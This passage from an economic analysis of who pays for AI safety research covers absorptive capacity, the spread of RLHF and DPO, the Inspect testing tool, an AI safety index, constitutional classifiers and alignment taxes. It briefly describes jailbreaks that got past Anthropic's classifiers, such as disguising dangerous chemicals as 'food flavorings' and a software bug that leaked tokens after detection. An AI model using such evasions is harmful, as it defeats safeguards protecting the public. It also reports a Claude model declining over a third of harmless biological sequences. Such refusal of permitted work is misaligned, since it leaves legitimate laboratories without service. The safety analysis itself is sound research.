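| Licensed | Stanford's patent on PageRank | It needed the patent holder's permission, and Stanford had promised exclusive rights to Google |
| Withheld | The sensitive information that Li and colleagues removed from WMDP | It cannot use the information unless the researchers share it privately |

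Access to a result can change over time. Anyone can use the PageRank method now that its patent has expired, and researchers can publish an attack once developers have fixed the flaw it exploits.

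## What a developer needs before it can use a published result

A developer can read a published safety method for free, but still has to pay to install it. In the earlier example, this cost was $2m for both developers. Real costs vary widely, partly because some developers already have staff who understand the research and others would have to hire them.

### Absorptive capacity

Before a company can use other people's research, it must be able to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave this ability its name and argued that it comes mostly from already knowing related things. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who began with LISP.

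Companies seem to learn in a similar way. Earlier studies found that companies doing their own research made better use of outside information. A company's research therefore keeps its staff able to understand other people's results, even when the projects fail.

One expert is often not enough for a developer to use published research. Many companies have what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. Suppose a small AI developer hires someone who reads every new paper on detecting deception in models. If the engineers who run its training don't understand the changes this person wants, the papers will have little effect on the product.

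Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a company that neglects a subject early may find it hard to catch up, because what its staff learn makes later learning easier. This adds to the harm from crowding out. A developer that closed its safety team because the government was funding similar research would save money at first, but might then be unable to use what the government's researchers found.

### What companies gain from university research

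In a 2023 study, Arora and colleagues tested whether 3,372 publicly traded American companies responded to free knowledge between 1986 and 2015. The researchers divided public science into published knowledge, trained people and inventions, and estimated how much of each was relevant to each company.

For knowledge, they counted papers by university and other non-corporate researchers in the fields where the company published. For inventions, they counted university patents in the technologies where the company held patents. For people, they used software to find PhD dissertations that resembled the company's patents. The software linked an MIT dissertation on chip wiring to the chipmaker Lattice, which hired the dissertation's author the following year.

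When a technology takes off, universities and companies both do more research on it, so university and company research rise together even if neither affects the other. Arora and colleagues therefore could not simply compare companies that had a lot of relevant science with companies that had little. They needed university research to change for reasons unrelated to technology, and they found such reasons in Congress.

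Subcommittees of the House and Senate review each federal agency's budget. Research budgets tended to be larger when more of a subcommittee's members were Democrats, and when the majority party held fewer of the seats, perhaps because it then had to fund more of what the other party wanted. The researchers used the division of seats to predict each agency's research budget, then worked out which fields the agency usually funded and which companies depended on those fields. In a simple comparison, companies with more relevant university patents also patented more themselves. When the researchers used only the changes in funding predicted by the division of seats, companies with more relevant university patents patented less.

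The method assumes that the division of seats affected these companies only through university research. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the same politicians also decide on government contracts. The researchers did account for federal grants and contracts that went directly to each company.

The table gives the estimated effects of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ from each other.

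| Increase in | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed | Research and development spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | No clear effect | No clear effect | Very small rise | No clear effect |
| Relevant PhDs | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% (weak evidence) |

These percentages are large partly because they describe a large change. One standard deviation would take the average company from 266 relevant university patents to 778, nearly three times as many. The researchers also extended the effect of a small change in a straight line, although their equation is a curve. Following the curve, the extra university patents would reduce company patents by about 25%, and the extra PhDs would raise them by about 38%. A more ordinary increase of 10% in relevant PhDs would raise company patents by about 3%.

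Companies also lost market value when relevant university patents increased. Arora and colleagues think start-ups use the patented inventions to compete with established companies. The fall in companies' research spending was therefore not simply a saving.

The study's result for published knowledge matters most for safety grants, since many of them produce papers. If AI developers behave like the average company in this study, a grant that also trains a PhD student may help developers more through the student than through the paper.

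*Management Science* accepted a revised version of the study in 2026, according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026). That version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, makes the more careful claim that publications produce little direct "contemporaneous" response on average. A company might still use a paper years later, and the study could easily miss that.

### Are AI companies different?

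Leading AI developers probably get more from papers than the average company. They employ many people with PhDs, who read new work online long before journals publish it. Arora and colleagues name AI as an exception to the general decline in company research. Companies' share of the papers at one major machine-learning conference rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016.

The study's results differed for companies at the technological frontier, the tenth with the most novel patents. More university patents did not reduce these companies' own patenting, and additional PhDs helped them more than they helped other companies. The published version reports that university papers also did more for research at companies near the frontier. This suggests that free safety research could help the leading developers most and do less for those furthest behind.

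The study is hard to apply to AI safety mainly because it counted patents, papers and leading scientists. Like patent citations, these counts miss a developer that simply adopts a published safety method. Google's parent company fits the study's sample, but OpenAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not, and the data end in 2015.

Even companies that read a lot of research miss some of it. *Bridging Academia and Industry* traced citations from patents to about 10 million academic articles. Companies, particularly young and science-oriented ones, gave disproportionate attention to discoveries made in geographic hubs. This held for 147 discoveries that more than one team made at about the same time, so better research in the hubs cannot fully explain it. A safety result from Stanford may therefore reach AI companies sooner than an equally good one from a university far from them. Funders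 who support researchers in many countries may need to pay for visits and introductions as well as papers.

### RLHF spread through people as well as papers

RLHF, the training method behind InstructGPT, came mainly from companies. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published an early version in 2017. It used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. OpenAI was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, promised it $30m that year, so donors also paid for some of OpenAI's research.

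Anyone could read the 2017 paper, but OpenAI itself took more than four years to turn the idea into InstructGPT. Much of the knowledge spread when researchers changed employers. Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, then joined OpenAI and worked on InstructGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the paper, left OpenAI and helped start Anthropic, which published its own work on RLHF in April 2022, within months of InstructGPT. Meta used the method for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba used it for its early Qwen chat models later that year.

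Meta's work on Llama 2 gives some idea of the installation cost. Although OpenAI had described how it trained InstructGPT, Meta still collected more than a million human comparisons of answers. It could not rely only on other people's data, because a system trained to score one model's answers becomes less reliable when a new model answers differently. At an assumed $3 each, a million comparisons would cost $3m, more than the whole installation cost in the earlier example.

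### Direct Preference Optimization made training simpler

RLHF is complicated to run. The developer first trains a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This means running several models together and generating new answers throughout training.

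Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the chatbot directly on the human comparisons. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the fact that the reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to request x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. The best model, π, satisfies

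r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Z(x) is very expensive to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the standard model of human preferences uses only the difference between the rewards for two answers. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out, and the developer never has to calculate it.

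If people preferred answer w to answer l, DPO adjusts the chatbot to reduce

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)])

where σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The number inside the outer brackets is then about 0.14, which σ converts to 53%. That is the implied chance that a person would prefer w, up from 50% before training.

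The researchers tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The largest model in these tests had 6 billion parameters, so developers could not tell from the paper whether the method would work on much bigger ones.

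None of the funding that the paper acknowledges was specifically for AI safety. It included money from the US Office of Naval Research, a Stanford seed grant for using generative AI in education, and a graduate fellowship. A Stanford research centre provided some of the computing. The team also benefited from work that companies had already paid for, including 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had published, so spillovers can go from companies to universities as well as the other way.

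Developers adopted DPO quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used it for Zephyr in October 2023. Mistral used it that December for a version of its Mixtral model, and in January 2024 DeepSeek reported using it too. Alibaba and Meta followed within a few months. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who wanted to adapt its models. Since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish complete training recipes, outsiders cannot tell how much these companies use DPO for their own main models.

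Large developers still had to adapt the method. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 describes two changes. Meta excluded the markers that show where an answer begins and ends from DPO's calculation. These markers appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO was training the model to make them both more and less likely, which could make it repeat itself or stop suddenly. Meta also added a term to keep the preferred answers from becoming less likely during training. An engineer could write either change in a few lines of code, but working out that the model needed them took a good understanding of the method.

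DPO does not remove the cost of collecting comparisons, and it trains a model towards whatever those comparisons reward. The Zephyr team reduced the collection cost by using comparisons made by another AI model, but wrote that they had aimed for helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produced harmful answers. Many developers can therefore adopt a method within a year even if it doesn't make all their models safer.

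### Inspect gives developers tools for testing

UK AISI's own staff built Inspect, a software package for testing AI models, so British taxpayers paid for it directly rather than through a grant to outside researchers. The institute released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it.

A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a way to score the results. Once a developer has set up the software, it can change the tasks without rebuilding the rest, so each later test costs less to install.

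In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect for finding bad behaviour in models. Researchers can also use Inspect to run some of Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. The software works with downloadable models, so anyone with enough computing power can test a Chinese or other open-weight model without the developer's help. Companies don't have to announce that they use free software, so public examples probably understate how widely they use Inspect.

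The developer still has to connect its unreleased models, write tests for its own products, and build closed environments where an AI agent can attempt a dangerous task without doing damage. It must also decide what to do if a model fails.

| Result | Who paid for the discovery | Public use by other developers | Work left for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI, its donors and Google | Anthropic after about five years, Meta after six | Collect comparisons, train a reward model and run reinforcement learning |
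| DPO | The US Navy, Stanford and other funders | Hugging Face after about five months, Meta after eleven | Collect comparisons and adapt the method to large models |
| Inspect | British taxpayers | Anthropic within 17 months | Connect models, write tests and act on the results |

DPO probably spread faster than RLHF partly because developers had already learned RLHF. Their absorptive capacity included preference comparisons, engineers and a good idea of what the training should achieve. They also had a strong commercial reason to adopt DPO, since both methods make chatbots more useful. A safety method that customers never notice may spread much more slowly.

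### What makes other methods harder to install

Academic researchers often have to test their methods on small models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about 67 times as many as the largest model in the original DPO tests, so each training example takes roughly 67 times as much computation. A university may not be able to afford that, so the developer has to find out for itself whether the method works at full size.

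A safety technique can have opposite effects on small and large models. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021 made small models worse at programming but large ones better. If they had tested only small models, a developer might have rejected a prompt that would have helped its large model.

Outsiders need a model's weights to develop methods that read or change its internal workings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the weights of their most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba kept theirs private, although most of them had released smaller or older models. Researchers can study these smaller or older models, but only the company's staff, or outsiders it gives access to, can check whether the findings hold for its best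 model.

Developers of open-weight models need safeguards that survive changes to the model, which is a harder research problem than filtering requests on a server. Anthropic can block dangerous requests and answers on its own servers with separate AI systems called constitutional classifiers. DeepSeek could publish a similar filter with its model, but people who run the model on their own computers could switch the filter off or train the safeguards out of the model itself. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released.

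A shortage of skilled staff is the obstacle that takes longest to fix with money. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Even if a company in that position decided to use every published method, it would first have to compete for the few people who know how.

### Have safety practices converged?

If free results were enough, developers' safety practices should become more alike over time. The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough check of this. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more advanced AI. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades into scores out of 4.3.

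The table combines these scores with results from safety benchmarks in the same report. HarmBench tests whether a model resists attempts to get harmful answers, and AIR-Bench tests whether it refuses requests that break common rules and policies. Agent red-teaming measures how well AI agents resist misuse and hidden instructions. The report gives no benchmark results for Meta.

| Developer | Overall score and grade | HarmBench (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Agent red-teaming (lower is better) |
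|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | 0.99 | 0.86 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 90.9 |

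The top three companies have an average overall score of 2.3, and the other six average 0.75. The gap does not seem to be closing. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the institute's previous edition, that the top performers had widened it. Since then, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen. Some of the change may come from the indicators the institute added for safety incidents and military use.

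The overall grades imperfectly measure whether companies use published research. They depend heavily on disclosure, so a company that does good work in private can score badly. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims. It also campaigns on AI risk, and two of the indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. A company could reject that call and still use every available safety method. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

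The benchmarks come closer to measuring whether safety methods work, but they have faults too. In Stanford's HELM Safety results, Google's model scores zero on a social bias test that requires answers in an exact form, probably because it used the wrong format. Google's average leaves out this zero, but Mistral's includes a score of 0.14 on the same test. Without that score, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to 0.81. Google's overall AIR-Bench score is also lower than all four category scores listed beneath it, and the report does not explain why.

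The benchmark results are more mixed than the grades. Alibaba and Z.ai both get a D− overall, but Alibaba equals OpenAI on HarmBench and Z.ai has the best score on AIR-Bench. Developers outside the leading group can evidently train models to refuse harmful requests. Mistral scores far lower on both tests, even though it was among the first companies to use DPO. The gap between the leaders and most of the others is much wider for agents, perhaps because research on protecting them is newer and developers have had less time to absorb it.

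Access to model internals cannot explain these differences. Because outside researchers can directly study the most advanced models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, those companies should find outside research the easiest to apply, but two of them have the lowest overall scores.

Developers may also fail to adopt a safety practice for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not, although they could use these as models. Copying the text would cost almost nothing, but keeping the promises in it could be expensive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened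 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Watermarking shows how much a legal requirement can matter. Google DeepMind released SynthID, its method for marking AI-written text, as free software in 2024. Two years later, the institute found no text watermarks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI or Mistral. A company may have good reasons not to adopt a free method. OpenAI had developed its own but worried that people could defeat it and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. In China, a national standard requires DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to label AI-generated content visibly where it could mislead people, and to include identifying information in every file.

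## The safety costs that research grants do not pay

A developer that installs a safeguard has to run it on every request. The developer may also lose customers whose requests the safeguard wrongly refuses, end up with a weaker model, or release its products later. The earlier example assumed a use cost of 5% of running costs. Anthropic's published figures for its constitutional classifiers include costs well above and well below 5%.

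### Extra computation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model produce examples of both, and trained two more models, called classifiers, on the examples. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway.

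An early version of Anthropic's classifiers resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot site, so it would have been useless in a product. Improved classifiers for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. They needed 23.7% more computing, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which Anthropic did not find statistically significant. The number of wrong refusals also depends on how much a developer wants to block. Similar classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

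For the large developer in the example, 23.7% would come to $237m a year, nearly four times the one-time cost of discovery.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper, although their first change raised its computing cost by half. Attackers had learned to disguise answers, for example by having the chatbot call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. So the team used one classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

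They then added a first classifier that uses less computation, reads all the traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the better classifier. Later they replaced this first classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. For a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

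The saving is easy to check. Suppose that running the better classifier on all traffic costs 1. The cheap classifier costs a third as much, so the two together cost

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the final system costs about 0.055, an eighth as much.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Queries refused |
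|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving over the expensive intermediate design. Compared with the old system, the saving is about 29-fold. If the old system added 23.7% to computing costs, the new one would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

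The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the old system refused only 0.073% of queries when the team measured it again. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the two intermediate designs. Some of these refusals are presumably correct, so the share of wrongly refused queries should be lower. Testers found only two, five and one weaknesses in the three newer designs, which is too few to rank them with confidence.

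At 1%, the large developer would pay $10m a year instead of $237m, and the small one would pay $0.2m instead of $4.7m. Research nearly eliminated the large developer's original bill, which no grant could have covered for long.

Anthropic did this research itself, as expected, since it was paying the bill, but it also drew on older public work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on linear probes by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Google has worked on similar filters, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a first check that uses little compute to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2001 method was AI safety research, so a grant may lower the use cost of a safeguard that nobody has thought of yet.

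Large developers already have a good reason to make a safeguard cheaper once they are running it. A grant probably adds more when a safeguard is so expensive that no company runs it, because then no company has an existing expense to reduce.

### Refusals that fall on a few customers

The overall refusal rate is low, at one query in 2,000, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry. The refusals mostly affect customers who work with dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons.

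*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often each of three Claude models declined when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Declined for toxins | Declined for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A laboratory that used Sonnet 5 for this would get no answer for more than a third of its harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 declined toxin sequences almost as often as Sonnet 5, a difference that could be due to chance, but it declined harmless ones only about a sixth as often. A developer may therefore be able to refuse far fewer legitimate requests without giving up much caution. This change would barely affect an average over all traffic, because few customers send such requests.

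### Training that preserves ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through a programming interface can easily switch to another company.

One cause of the loss is that a model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so a change in training that makes it refuse dangerous requests may also make it worse at mathematics. Two recent methods remove the part of each change that is likely to harm other abilities.

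Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from a simple fact about matrices. Let W be a table of parameters in the model, and let K hold the model's internal representations of ordinary text. This part of the model computes WK. If safety training changes W by Δ, the result becomes

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

When ΔK is zero, the model processes that text exactly as before. The researchers used 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code to find changes that keep ΔK close to zero, and restricted safety training to those changes.

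Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, work with the gradient itself. They estimate which directions matter for being helpful and truthful, using up to 200 examples for each, and subtract them from the safety gradient g:

new gradient = g − U(Uᵀg)

where the columns of U are the directions to protect. Those directions shift as the model changes, so the software estimates them again every few steps.

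Both teams tested their methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. Niu and colleagues compared their method with SafeRLHF, an earlier safety method, while the other team used ordinary safety training as its comparison.

| Study | Test | Before | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Mathematics (MATH) | 74.8 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
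| Niu and colleagues | Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench, lower is better) | 13.8 | 32.3 | 0.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

SafeRLHF did badly here at both mathematics and safety, so its fall in mathematics from 74.8 to 44.6 overstates how much ability a model has to lose to become safer. Another existing method, BFPO, kept the mathematics score at 74.6, but 11.3% of harmful requests still succeeded. The new method makes the model much safer than BFPO does, with about the same loss of ability.

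Neither method fully prevents safety training from reducing a model's other abilities. Sun and colleagues' method restored instruction-following on the Qwen model but lowered its general knowledge slightly further. On Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary safety training cut the instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3, and the new method raised it only to 57.7. Niu and colleagues found that using more ordinary examples preserved more ability but made the model less safe, so developers still have to trade ability against safety.

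The makers of these models had also already given them some alignment training. The scores therefore measure the alignment tax of additional safety training, and the full tax could be larger or smaller. Much bigger models may also behave differently.

Methods that protect a model's ability during safety training make that training more expensive. In one test, Sun and colleagues' method lengthened it by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in ordinary training data, a common way to protect ability, took 4 hours 5 minutes. A developer pays for the longer training once per model, but a loss of ability affects every use, so the extra expense is worthwhile for a model with many users.

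Both teams work mainly at universities and have released their code, so any developer can try these methods.

### Delay

Better methods do less to reduce delay, because some safety work takes time however much money a developer has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, as well as invest in preventing risks, so that the prevention could keep up.

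*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with legislative proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a "speed limit", and a slower pace of development. The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new leading model and using it to help build the next one.

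Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

A company could still sell its new model during the wait. Anthropic's commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so its staff could use the model for safety research from the first day. But the company loses some progress on its next model.

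The value of the lost progress depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose a developer spends $1,000m a year on research to make its models more capable, and the new model would make this research 10%, 30% or 100% more productive than the old one. Valuing the lost progress at what the developer spends on research gives the following cost for each new model, in $m.

| Gain in productivity from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
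|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 16 | 25 |
| 30% | 12 | 49 | 74 |
| 100% | 38 | 164 | 247 |

If the new model makes research at least 37% more productive, a 60-day wait costs more than the $60m discovery in the earlier example. A 90-day wait does so if the gain is at least 25%. The developer would pay again for each leading model, so with two such models a year and a gain of 30% from each, 60-day waits would cost almost $100m a year.

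This calculation leaves out competition. A company that waits alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, which could cost it far more than the table shows. If a law makes every leading company wait, none gains on the others, and much of the private cost disappears, although everyone gets better models later. Investors did not seem worried by Anthropic's 14 days. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

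Some critics think these waits are far too short. Häggström calls 14 days inadequate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Lifland also doubts that using AI to speed up safety research would shorten the time needed to a year or two. If Lifland is right, delay will cost far more than the research itself, and funders could not avoid that cost by paying for more research at once.

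Research can do more to shorten ordinary delays before a release. Leike describes collecting prompts and example answers, training the model on them, collecting comparisons, training again, and having people evaluate the result. Many of these steps depend on the one before, so hiring more people can speed up the work only to a limited extent. The six months that OpenAI saved by reusing data and software would be worth about $500m in sales to the large developer in the example. Free tools such as Inspect, the British institute's testing software, may save other developers some of that time.

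### Work that each new model requires

The earlier example counted installation only once, but much of that work has to be repeated for each new model. Anthropic's probe, for example, is cheap to run because it uses the internal numbers of one particular chatbot, but this also means the company has to train a new probe when it replaces the chatbot.

Testing also has to be repeated. For the first classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these testers spent 4,720 hours on it. Testers of the final system spent about 1,736 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $472,000 for the first system and $174,000 for the final one. Anthropic paid much less, about $95,000 for the first programme, because most of the money went to people who found something. These figures leave out its own employees'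 time.

A developer cannot skip such tests by relying on someone else's results. During the first programme, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked, but a mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier detected harmful content. Another company that installed the same classifier could make a different mistake in its own software.

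Developers also have to document the risks of each model, protect it from theft, and keep staff ready to respond when something goes wrong. Amodei's proposals would add to this work by requiring companies to assess risks, support audits, and host outside evaluators.

These costs burden small developers most. Suppose both developers in the example release four models a year and spend $2m to fit and test the safeguard on each one. Over five years, each developer would spend $40m on installation, instead of the $2m for a single model.

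| Five-year cost, in $m | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (F) | 60 | 60 |
| Installation (I) for 20 models | 40 | 40 |
| Use (U) | 250 | 5 |
| Total if the developer pays F | 350 | 105 |
| Total if the public pays F | 290 | 45 |

With one installation, the small developer paid $7m over five years after the public covered the discovery. With several installations, it pays $45m, or 45% of its running costs, and might well decide against the safeguard. If a grant paid for shared software that cut the cost of each installation after the first to $0.5m, the developer's bill would fall to $16.5m. Routine software like this may therefore help the developer more than another discovery would.

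Safety costs a developer the most when it has to withhold a finished product. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Suppose a company has spent $500m on a model that would bring in $700m after running costs, and tests then reveal a dangerous fault that nobody knows how to fix. The $500m is gone either way, so withholding the model costs the company the $700m it could still earn. A grant helps if researchers use it to find a fix. But if it pays for better tests, the company may find more faults and have to withhold more products. The tests would still be worth having, because releasing a faulty model might do outsiders far more than $700m in harm.

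### Does anyone pay for discovery only once?

Discovery is a one-time cost only if the method keeps working. Leike considers a future in which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Developers would want to use aligned systems for this work, even if they needed far more computing than unaligned ones. How large an alignment tax developers could accept depends on whether each generation of models needs new alignment work or one solution works for all of them.

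Suppose each generation needs a fixed amount of new work, which would cost 1% of the new model's development cost if there were no tax. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount:

1% + (1,000% × 1%) = 1% + 10% = 11%

For a model that costs $1,000m to develop, alignment would cost $110m instead of $10m. A tax that would make a chatbot uncompetitive is affordable for these systems because they have a limited amount of work to do and don't compete for customers. Leike thinks even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. But if the alignment work costs 1% of development before the tax, a hundredfold tax would make it about as expensive as developing the model. Such a tax would be affordable only if the work were smaller to begin with.

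The calculation also assumes that the tax stays about the same. Each generation would help align the next, so the cost would build up if aligned systems became less and less efficient compared with unaligned ones. If the cost doubled with each generation, alignment would take 11% of one model's development cost, then 22% and 44% for the next two models.

The other possibility is that researchers could find a solution that works for models of any capability. Success then depends on whether people can raise enough money to find it before it is too late. Suppose the research would cost $1bn without a tax and $11bn with one. If the world could raise $50bn in time, the tax would waste $10bn but would not stop the research. If it could raise only $5bn, the tax would prevent researchers from finding the solution in time.

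Anthropic's classifiers fall in between. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the first programme but did in a later one, and by January 2026 the company had identified two kinds of attack that got past the old design. It had to pay for more research within a year of publishing that design, but it did not have to start again, because it kept the idea of writing down the forbidden subjects and generating training examples from them. This is only one safeguard, and attackers were trying to defeat it. A method that faces no attackers might last longer, unless it fails for some other reason as models become more capable.

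If each generation of models needs new work, a grant programme has to keep up with the developers. The Alignment Project took almost seven months to choose its projects, which then run for up to two years. A developer that releases four models a year could release ten between the start of selection and the end of the projects. A standing team or a regularly updated set of tools would suit this case better than a single round of grants. Public money would also run short, because at $110m per generation, a single model would need about three times the funding of the Alignment Project's first round. The developer could afford this more easily, since the cost is a modest share of what it already spends on the model.

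If one solution would work for every generation, a funder should care much less about how quickly it is adopted or whether this year's products use it. The funder should accept a high chance of failure and pay for long projects, because one success would make further discovery unnecessary. Resolution hopes to automate much of its research, so its donor could end up paying Leike's tax. With a 1,000% tax, a budget of $160m would buy only as much work as $14.5m would without one.

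Nobody knows yet which case is closer to the truth, so a sensible programme would fund some work on each. It could also ask applicants to test their methods on several generations of models. A method that worked on three generations might still fail on a fourth, but funders would have better grounds for treating the cost of discovering it as already paid.

### What could pay the remaining costs

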